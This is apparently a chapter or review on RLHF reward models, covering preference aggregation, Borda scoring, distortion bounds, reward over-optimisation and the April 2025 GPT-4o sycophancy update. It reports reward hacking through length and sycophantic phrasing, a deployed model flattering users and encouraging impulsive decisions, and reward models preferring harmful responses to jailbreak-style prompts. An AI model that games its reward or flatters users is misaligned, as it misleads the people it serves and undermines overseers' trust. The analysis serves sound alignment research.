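A reward model that can give each response any score will score x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y. Anyone who prefers y to some third response also prefers x to it, so x has the higher win rate. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, apply this to people who have different goals but all reject unsafe behaviour. If each person's aversion to unsafe behaviour outweighs their other goals, the reward model scores every safe course of action above every unsafe one.

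When people disagree, Lin and Brown give a threshold for the share of the data one group must exceed for the model to adopt that group's entire ranking. In the example, A's supporters would need to supply more than two thirds of the data. Lin and Brown also trained a reward model for two simulated movement tasks in which one group had supplied ten times as much data as the others. The model scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, as the theory predicts. It also gave much higher scores to movements that suited the group with the most data.

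A real reward model can't set each response's score independently, because one network computes all of them. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show that this constraint can reverse even a unanimous preference. They study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features of a response. Developers get such a reward when they freeze a pretrained network and train only its last layer.

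For example, suppose the reward model can use only the number of correct facts in a reply and its warmth. Four-fifths of annotators prefer the reply with more facts and use warmth to break ties. The other fifth prefer the warmer reply and use facts to break ties. Annotators compare all pairs of these four replies equally often:

| Reply | Facts | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 0 | 1.60 |
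| X | 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Y | 0 | 1.1 | −0.61 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | −0.55 |

Every annotator likes warmth, so they all prefer Y to Z, since neither reply contains any facts and Y is warmer. But the best-fitting weights are 0.16 per fact and −0.55 per unit of warmth, so the model penalises warmth and ranks Z above Y. This happens because W and X each beat Z with 80 percent of the vote, although W has ten facts and X only one. A weight on facts large enough to give X a clear lead would make W's predicted lead far too big, so the model can give X that lead only by subtracting points for warmth. The preference for Y over Z has little influence on the fit because the two replies are so similar.

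Each group's ranking could have come from a linear reward, so a linear model could respect the unanimous preference, but the loss is lower for weights that reverse it. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with a broad family of convex loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the result to richer classes of reward. These theorems show that such reversals are possible, but not that they are common in large networks that learn their own features.

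Ge and colleagues propose a different rule for linear rewards. It fills the ranking from the top, at each step choosing the response with the most majority wins and skipping any that would make the ranking impossible for a linear reward to produce. If everyone prefers one response to another, the rule never ranks the second above the first. In the example with four replies, it gives W, X, Y, Z, the ranking of the larger group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the rule also reproduces the ranking by majority preference whenever a linear reward can express it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presented an algorithm that violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model on synthetic and real data. The algorithm is limited to linear rewards, and it is not yet known whether it can be extended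 to other kinds.

### Broadly acceptable or merely bland?

One reasonable defence of Borda's rule, described by Halpern and colleagues, is that it favours broadly acceptable answers. In the first example, 45 percent of people rank A last, while nobody ranks B last and 45 percent rank it first. Someone who had to give everyone the same answer could sensibly choose B, even though a majority prefers A. The classic objection is that the rule also favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

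Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula that helps weigh the two positions. A response's Borda score is the average, over people, of its percentile in each person's ranking of the alternatives. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile in one person's ranking therefore counts the same whether that person hardly notices the difference or depends on it. In their example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are American aid for students from poorer families. The few who need the grants lose far more by not hearing about them, but the reward model learns to leave the information out.

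Giving more weight to intense preferences isn't always better, because it also gives more influence to people with extreme views, a danger that Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average welfare if hidden context affects every response in the same random way, independently of the others. Ordinary carelessness might come close to this. A difference in income does not, since it affects some responses much more than others. (The gap can be large, and researchers measure the worst case by a ratio called distortion.)

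A compromise can also be a poor outcome when labels disagree because the labelers followed different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some labels show which response is more helpful and others show which is less harmful. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data under the opposite instruction, so that the prompt would not reveal which instruction applied. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

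| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful response about a quarter of the time. A developer who wanted a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests would not consider this a good compromise. Distributional preference learning, a proposed remedy, predicts a range of scores for each response, which can reveal that the labels conflict.

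Whether Borda's rule favours a bland answer also depends on which other answers are in the sample. Suppose again that half the users want blunt comments on a draft, the other half want gentle ones, and everyone ranks moderate comments in between. All three have a Borda score of 0.5. Now add generic comments, which everyone ranks between moderate comments and the style they dislike. Moderate comments rise to 0.67 and come first. If we instead add well-judged comments that everyone ranks second, just above moderate ones, moderate comments fall to 0.33 and come last. Users' opinions of blunt, moderate and gentle comments are the same in both cases. A developer who defends the result as a consensus would therefore also have to defend the choice of alternatives that annotators saw.

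## Does the size of a reward difference mean anything?

In classical reinforcement learning, the size of a reward difference matters whenever outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is worth 2 with 95 percent probability and otherwise ends in disaster. If the disaster is worth −10, the risky action has an expected reward of 1.4, so it is better. If the disaster is worth −30, the expected reward is 0.4, so the safe action is better. The three outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, so their order alone does not determine which action is better.

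Choosing a language model's response is a similar gamble when the type of user is unknown. A response may help some users a great deal and slightly annoy the rest, and whether it is worth giving depends on how much each group gains or loses. Annotators usually report only which response they prefer. The sizes of the scores in RLHF come from how often annotators choose each response, which is not the same as how strongly they prefer it.

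### What the data leave undetermined

Even a classical reward function is not unique. Multiplying every reward in chess by ten leaves the best moves unchanged. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved the same for potential-based shaping, which gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The intermediate potentials cancel in the discounted sum. If the final state has a potential of 0, every return from the starting state s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence.

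In chess with γ at 1, a designer could set the potential at 0.01 per point of material advantage. Capturing a queen, which is worth nine points, then earns 0.09 immediately, but the program loses the bonus for any remaining advantage when the game ends. If it could keep the bonus, it might delay a win to capture more pieces.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of data unchanged. These changes are harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same policy. Unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories under Bradley-Terry noise determine the reward function except for shaping and its values for steps the agent can never reach. For single responses, shaping adds the same constant to every score for a prompt, which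 is harmless in training, as noted earlier.

| Change to the scores | Changes Bradley-Terry choices? | Changes the best behaviour? | Changes the policy under a KL penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant for one prompt | No | No | No |
| Add potential-based shaping, when all trajectories share a start | No | No | No |
| Double every score | Yes, a 73% share becomes 88% | No | Yes |
| Stretch some gaps more than others but keep the order | Yes | Only if outcomes are uncertain | Yes |

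However, the free constant means that developers can't reliably use the scores to compare responses to different prompts. If an answer about tax scores 3 and a poem scores 1, the tax answer isn't necessarily better. A developer who keeps only responses that score above 2 may therefore be selecting them by prompt rather than by quality.

Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but doubling the gap between two scores changes them. Raheja and Pochhi call the reward "scale-free" because preferences depend only on differences, but this shows only that shifting the scores has no effect. The scale matters in RLHF because doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving β. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and β at 1, doubling the scores raises the optimal policy's chance of producing the top-scoring response from 34 to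 66 percent.

Some ambiguities are harmless in training and matter only when the environment changes. Suppose an action succeeds half the time and we can learn only its average value from the data, which is 1. Success could be worth 2 and failure 0, or both could be worth 1. In a new environment where the action succeeds 90 percent of the time, its average value is 1.8 in the first case and still 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a Q-function has this ambiguity if the reward can depend on the next state. Comparisons based on total reward avoid it. But if people judge by regret, their choices depend on advantages, which are computed from the Q-function, so the ambiguity would return.

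### How errors supply the scale

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators err less often when the difference in reward is larger, so their error rate measures the size of that difference. Comparisons from an annotator who never makes mistakes show only the order of the options. This is why Skalse and colleagues single out error-free comparisons as insufficient for finding the best policy when outcomes are uncertain.

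Very large reward differences are hard to estimate from how often annotators choose each outcome. In the opening example, an annotator comparing the safe outcome with a disaster worth −10 would choose the disaster about once in 60,000 comparisons. If the disaster were worth −30, they would practically never choose it. No ordinary dataset compares one pair often enough to tell these cases apart, even though the best action depends on which one is true.

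The scale also depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. Under the logistic function, a share of 99.9 percent corresponds to a gap 6.9 times as large as a share of 73 percent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the ratio is 5.0. Preferences between lotteries don't require any such assumption, but standard labelling doesn't record them. Skalse and colleagues show that such preferences determine the reward up to shaping and multiplication by a positive number, which fixes the relative sizes of the gaps.

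Even when the logistic function is right, a reward gap may reflect how easily people can tell two responses apart. If 99 percent of annotators prefer a response to the same response with a spelling mistake, the fitted gap is 4.6. If two other responses differ in the dose of a medicine, and only 60 percent of annotators choose the correct one because the error is hard to notice, the gap is 0.4. Yet a wrong dose is far more serious than a spelling mistake. Annotators also differ in how carefully they work. If two people have the same utilities but one chooses the better response 88 percent of the time and the other 62 percent, their gaps are 2 and 0.5. Pooling their choices gives a gap of about 1.1, which is accurate for neither of them.

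The difference between two fitted rewards measures strength of preference only if everyone shares one utility function and one noise level that is constant across pairs.

### A wrong sign from accurate data

Different utilities can do more than distort a gap. Suppose 30 percent of people gain 4 units from response y compared with y′, and the other 70 percent lose 1. Average welfare favours y by

0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5.

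If everyone chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, the share of choices that go to y is

0.3 × σ(4) + 0.7 × σ(−1) = 0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.483.

A reward model fitted to an unlimited number of these choices gives y a score about 0.07 lower than y′, so the gap has the wrong sign. If the reference model produces both responses equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy produces y′ about twice as often as y. Training has then lowered average welfare. (This assumes that a unit means the same for everyone, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.)

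The error arises because the logistic function flattens out. Someone who gains 1 unit from y chooses it 73 percent of the time, and someone who gains 4 chooses it 98 percent of the time. The second preference is four times as strong, but the probability of choosing y is only 25 percentage points higher. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that populations with different average welfare can produce identical choice shares unless choice probabilities are linear in utility differences.

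Noisier annotators would give the gap the right sign in this case. If every utility difference had a tenth of its effect on people's choices, y would get 51.2 percent of the choices, because the logistic function is nearly straight for small differences. If people never made errors, y would get only 30 percent. The sign changes when the differences have about 85 percent of their original effect, so the example is close to the boundary. A developer who knew only the 48.3 percent figure couldn't tell which side of the boundary the population was on.

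### How much average welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad such errors can get, using a measure called distortion. This is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the average welfare a method reaches. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method reaches only half the best achievable average welfare.

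The analysis covers one prompt with a finite list of responses and an unlimited number of annotators. Each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and each person prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where η is the same for everyone and sets how strongly utilities affect choices. The two responses in each pair are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Training can give each response any score and any probability that the KL limit allows.

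If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

D = (η/4) / (σ(η) − ½)

when the list of responses is long. This is the slope of the choice curve at zero divided by its average slope up to the largest possible difference, so it measures how much the curve flattens. It is roughly η/2 when η is large. (Nash learning, which works without a single score, attains this bound.) For reward-based training without a KL penalty, the distortion is at most D². When η is large, it is also at least about η, or twice the minimum for any method.

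| η | How often people choose correctly when the difference is largest | Lower bound for any method | Upper bound for reward-based training without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which every comparison splits evenly. With η at 5, suppose 2.5 percent of people have a utility of 1 for response a and 0 for the others. The remaining 97.5 percent have a utility of 0 for a and 0.01 for each of the others. The minority nearly always choose a, while the majority choose almost at random but slightly favor the alternative to a. These effects cancel, so every response wins half its comparisons. No method can identify a from such data, even though its average welfare is 2.5 times that of any other response.

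Reward-based training has a weaker guarantee because it ranks responses by how they do against the average alternative. The proof therefore needs two comparisons, first between the chosen response and the average alternative, then between the average alternative and the best response. Each can weaken the guarantee by a factor of D.

A KL penalty can make the outcome much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct cases where the distortion of reward-based training grows exponentially with η. For example, suppose η is 10, and 999 people in 1,000 have utilities of 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b. The remaining person has a utility of 1 for b and 0 for the others. Average welfare is about 0.1 for a but only 0.001 for b. However, b beats c slightly more often than a does, because the one person who likes b nearly always chooses it. If c appears in the sample more than about 1,100 times as often as a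 or b, the comparisons with c dominate and the reward model scores b above a. Suppose also that the reference model almost never produces c, and the penalty is strong enough to keep it that way. The policy's outputs are then almost all a or b, and training shifts them towards b, which has about a hundredth of a's average welfare.

That example requires annotators to see mainly responses that the reference model hardly ever writes. Developers often sample the compared responses from the reference model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can then be. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed η. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Arena, a public comparison site that fits the same kind of scores and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

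These are worst cases, and nobody has measured η for a real population of annotators. The small repeat test described earlier gives a rough idea of its size. Participants repeated 73.9 percent of their strong preferences, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of about 1.7. If no gap were larger than that, the minimum distortion would be 1.2, and the distortion of reward-based training without a KL penalty would stay below about 1.5. But the gap between a useful answer and a dangerous one is probably much larger. The practical importance of the bounds is also in dispute. A 2026 follow-up paper by Oko and colleagues is subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

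### Asking each person for more

The bound for all methods applies when each person makes a single comparison. A second comparison can help, but only if the method links a person's two answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still applies to any method, including standard RLHF, that rarely chooses a Condorcet loser, meaning a response that a majority ranks below each of the others. In the population where every comparison splits evenly, a second answer would provide a little information. If each person's errors are independent, someone who compares *a* with two other responses would choose *a* both times or neither time in 51.2 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for any other response. Detecting this difference reliably would take several thousand people.

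Halpern and colleagues report stronger results for models in which utility is a weighted sum of known features. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of types of people. Developers could then maximise something other than average welfare. For example, one response might give everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Average welfare is 2 in both cases, but Nash welfare, the product of utilities, is higher for the first. With one comparison per person, developers can't choose by Nash welfare, because an evenly divided population and an indifferent one both split their votes equally.

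Another option is to ask people for the best of three responses. Suppose half the users prefer blunt comments to moderate ones and moderate ones to gentle ones, and the other half have the reverse order. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when choosing the best of all three, these users never pick moderate comments, while indifferent users would pick them a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that best-of-three choices identify nearly everything about the distribution of utilities, again under structural conditions. In the example, these choices would not show whether moderate comments are a tolerable compromise, because if people always pick their favourite, nobody picks moderate comments whether they are tolerable or not.

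Graded labels record how strongly a rater prefers one response, with options such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Developers have usually added these grades to the Bradley-Terry loss with numbers chosen by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring score gaps larger by 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on the grade. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn the boundaries between grades from the data instead. Suppose the boundaries are at score gaps of −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. A gap of 1 then gives a 27 percent chance of "significantly better", 35 percent for "slightly better", 20 percent for a tie and 18 percent for the two grades favoring the other response. Training adjusts the scores and boundaries to make the recorded grades as probable as possible.

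Afsharrad and colleagues report that their method matches or exceeds the hand-set methods on several benchmarks. Their models predict the grade to within one level about 85 percent of the time, although on a short scale a guess near the middle would often come that close. The method assumes that everyone uses the same boundaries, so that one person's "much better" means the same as another's.

Even if it does, a single score can lose the information. In the 30/70 example, suppose the minority call y "much better" and the majority call it "slightly worse". With the boundaries above, the best-fitting gap is about −0.3, so the model still scores y′ higher. A developer could average the grades instead, but the average favours y only if "much better" counts for more than 2.3 times as much as "slightly better", and the labels do not supply that ratio.

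Response times are easier to collect, because the labelling software can record them automatically. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but they also differ in speed and take longer over difficult texts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups, such as the choices of one annotator. It assumes that a faster choice within a group indicates a stronger preference, but makes no assumption about how much stronger. Training then favours scores that put the chosen response ahead in every pair and give faster choices larger score gaps. For example, in a group of two choices, gaps of 1.7 for the faster and 0.5 for the slower have a likelihood of 0.42, compared with 0.17 if the gaps are swapped. With only one choice in a group, the method is the same as Bradley-Terry training.

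In tests with artificial data, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83 percent of the data. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, which confirms that it came from the times. But the times were simulated so that larger utility differences produced faster responses, and these tests don't show how reliably people behave that way. Someone may take a long time over a choice because it matters a lot to them. Comparing times within each annotator also removes any information about whether one annotator cares more than another. Even with perfect timing data, the method would not reveal that the minority in the 30/70 example has four times as much at stake.

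## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a reward model?

When developers train a policy hard against a reward model, the policy's responses usually improve at first and can then get worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. Training past the point where a higher score still means a better response is called over-optimisation. It shows that one of the assumptions Lambert and colleagues listed, that a higher reward means better behaviour, can fail. Researchers measure the score and the quality of the responses separately during training to find out when this happens.

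### A reward model in place of people

Tracking quality with human judges takes a great many labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The models belonged to the GPT-3 family and are long out of date, but later studies still copy the design.

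The experiments optimised the policy either with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the resulting policy from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score's gain followed

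best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. (Gao and colleagues write α and β, but β already stands for the penalty coefficient here.) For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The second formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The first passed a demanding test: the researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000.

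Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The gold score at any given distance from the initial policy was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

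Noise in the proxy can't by itself explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then adds half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but never declines. A decline requires a relationship that holds in the proxy's training data but breaks down outside it. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

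Retraining the reward model on fresh responses should reduce this problem. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds, with a and b unchanged across rounds, the formula predicts an additional gain of b d log k. Gao and colleagues derived this from their fit but did not test it.

### More comparisons help slowly

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a given number of comparisons allows a policy to go. In their theory, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

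σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first term in the minimum comes from the fact that moving a KL divergence of K from the starting policy is roughly like choosing the best of e^K samples. The second comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. If M is 100,000 and p is 1 percent, the second term is about 7.6, and a KL divergence above that can't raise the limit.

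They tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) grows by only 40 percent.

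Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed language model rather than training a policy, and they used no human labels. They located each peak with the gold model. A developer doesn't have that model, so in practice someone has to judge the responses to find the peak.

In their theory, pushing past the limit wastes effort but does no harm, because the reward model scores each response by its expected true reward given the data. A response unlike anything in the comparisons therefore gets an average score. Ordinary reward models don't guarantee this, so pushing past the limit can do harm.

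### A rare response with a high score

Suppose the reward model correctly gives 0 to every ordinary response to a prompt, but gives 10 to one strange response whose true value is −5. The reference model produces the strange response once in a million responses. Averaged over the reference model's responses, the reward model's error is 0.000015, and a test set of sampled pairs would almost certainly not contain the strange response.

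The formula for the optimal policy shows that training with β = 0.5 yields a policy that gives the strange response 99.8 percent of the time, so its average true value is about −5. With β = 1, the policy gives it 2 percent of the time, and the average is about −0.1. A strong enough KL penalty would therefore have prevented this failure. But the developer doesn't know how rare the response is or how much the reward model overrates it, and the safe value of β depends on both.

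In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues prove general results of this kind that relate a reward model's error to the trained policy's regret (its shortfall from the best possible policy). A sufficiently small error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, some distributions of training data allow high regret, and penalties such as the KL penalty do not remove the problem in general.

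Real failures are usually more ordinary than one strange response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes reward models that give extra points for length or sycophantic phrasing, which policy training then exploits. It proposes splitting the network's internal representation of a response into two parts, computing the score from only one, and using adversarial training to strip the other of anything that predicts preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) instead proposes building the score from a small number of non-negative factors, which it treats as uncertain. Both papers report less exploitation than with standard reward models.

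When people disagree, using these remedies requires someone to decide which features shouldn't count toward the score. Length was the most common cause of diverging preferences in the samples that Zhang and colleagues read, and for people who want more detail, it is part of what makes an answer good. The labels don't show whether length itself was the reason for a choice. The adversarial step can't determine this either, because it moves anything that predicts the labels out of the part the score ignores.

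### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, but how useful that accuracy is depends on how they will use the model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. Models that led on the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the new one.

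The benchmark was a good predictor of performance in best-of-n sampling. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. The correlation between benchmark score and test performance was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score only roughly predicted how well a policy trained against it with PPO would perform. They trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as a comparable model trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which were built on a different base model from the policy, hardly improved it. Performance also dropped sharply when the reward model had been trained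 on a different set of prompts from the policy. They therefore recommend using a good reward model's training recipe in one's own setup instead of using the model itself.

Part of the explanation is that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. If the reward model scores them all between 0.50 and 0.51, it may rank them perfectly, but the policy gets almost no signal about which to produce more often. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold.

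In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, again using one reward model in place of people. They varied how many of each proxy's training pairs came from the policy being trained ("on-policy") and how many came from other models ("off-policy"). They also compressed the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale before training.

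| Reward model | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All pairs off-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one round of training, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with off-policy accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. They say the relationship can differ with other models.

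In the first rounds, training on some proxies even beat training on the true reward, but with longer training the gains from these proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. Reward models that were accurate off-policy but inaccurate on-policy trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. This is a practical counterpart to the rare-response example, because low error on one set of responses did not guarantee low error on the responses that training produced.

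All of this evidence concerns true rewards from a single source or tests that mostly have correct answers. A reward model could do well by these measures and still serve one group of users much better than another.

### When a slim majority takes almost everything

Training can also go wrong when the reward model is perfect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two responses, one of which 51 percent of people prefer. A Bradley-Terry model reproduces this split with a score gap of log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes reward always gives the majority's response, which is the preference collapse mentioned earlier.

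With the KL penalty, the outcome depends on β. If the reference model produces both responses equally often, the trained policy gives the majority's response 51 percent of the time at β = 1, which matches the population, 60 percent at β = 0.1, and 98 percent at β = 0.01. The match at β = 1 depends on the reference model's equal split, however. If the reference model produces the majority's response only 20 percent of the time, the policy trained at β = 1 produces it 21 percent of the time, so it stays close to the reference model. Xiao and colleagues regard this as a bias of the KL penalty itself, which even a flawless reward model wouldn't correct.

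They propose replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, −log π(y|x), so that the objective becomes

E[ r(x, y) − log π(y|x) ].

Its optimum gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so the two responses appear 51 and 49 percent of the time regardless of how often the reference model produced them. This is the same as keeping the KL penalty, setting β to 1 and using a reference model that assigns every possible text the same probability. Nearly all possible texts are gibberish, and there are so many that together they would get most of the probability even if each scored 100 points lower than the good answers. The practical version is therefore limited to responses that resemble natural language.

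Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution implied by the reward model. Their method reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. This shows that the method moves the policy closer to its target, but not that people are happier with the results.

Whether the target is good depends on the use. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that always states the majority's view is useless for this. But if annotators split 80 to 20 on a factual question because a fifth of them made a mistake, a policy that matches the split would repeat the mistake a fifth of the time.

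When the split is a real difference in taste, matching it satisfies fewer people on average than always giving the majority's choice. If users split 80 to 20 between two responses, the majority's choice suits 80 percent of them, but a policy that matches the split suits only 68 percent on average, because it has no information about which users prefer which response. Matching does give the minority what it wants some of the time, which some people would call fairer, and a user who asks for several responses will see both kinds.

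### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of over-optimisation in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

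OpenAI's usual checks had not stopped the release. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good.

The user trial could hardly have caught this problem, since it relied on much the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal. If people like being agreed with, they will reward flattery both when they rate a response and when they try the finished model. A more accurate model of thumbs-up ratings might have made the flattery worse. Gao and colleagues mention that this gap between what people label as good and what they intend is another source of over-optimisation, but their gold-model experiment leaves it out.

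The account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, and includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the new signal. It does show that a developer can combine several reward signals, each defensible on its own, and end up rewarding something nobody asked for.

### Model error or aggregation?

A reward model's scores can be wrong because it was trained on too few comparisons or learned a shortcut. Badly specified classical reward functions have a similar fault. More data, better networks and fresh labels on the policy's own responses can reduce the reward model's error.

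Aggregating preferences can still cause harm when the reward model fits the data perfectly, because a single score has to represent people who want different things. Halpern and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data and unrestricted scores, the higher a response's Borda score, the more the optimal policy raises its probability relative to the reference model. The trained policy therefore follows the Borda voting rule, including its mistakes.

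In the earlier 30/70 example, perfectly fitted scores favour the response with the lower average welfare. Average welfare therefore falls from the start and keeps falling as developers lower β. Unlike the curve that Gao and colleagues found, it has no initial rise and no peak at which to stop.

The experiments with gold models can't detect this. Gao, Aouad, Razin and their colleagues each took all their labels from one scorer, so there was no disagreement to aggregate. Aouad and colleagues added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels, but there was still a single set of true rewards. By contrast, the calculations by Siththaranjan and by Gölz and their colleagues show what aggregation does with unlimited comparisons, so they are little help in estimating how much model error a real system would add.

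An experiment could separate model error from aggregation as sources of loss by giving each group of simulated annotators its own gold model. Researchers would draw each label from a random group, train policies on more and more comparisons, and record every group's gold score. Losses that shrink as comparisons are added come from model error, and if the reward model is flexible enough to fit the data, those that remain after the fitted scores settle come from aggregation.

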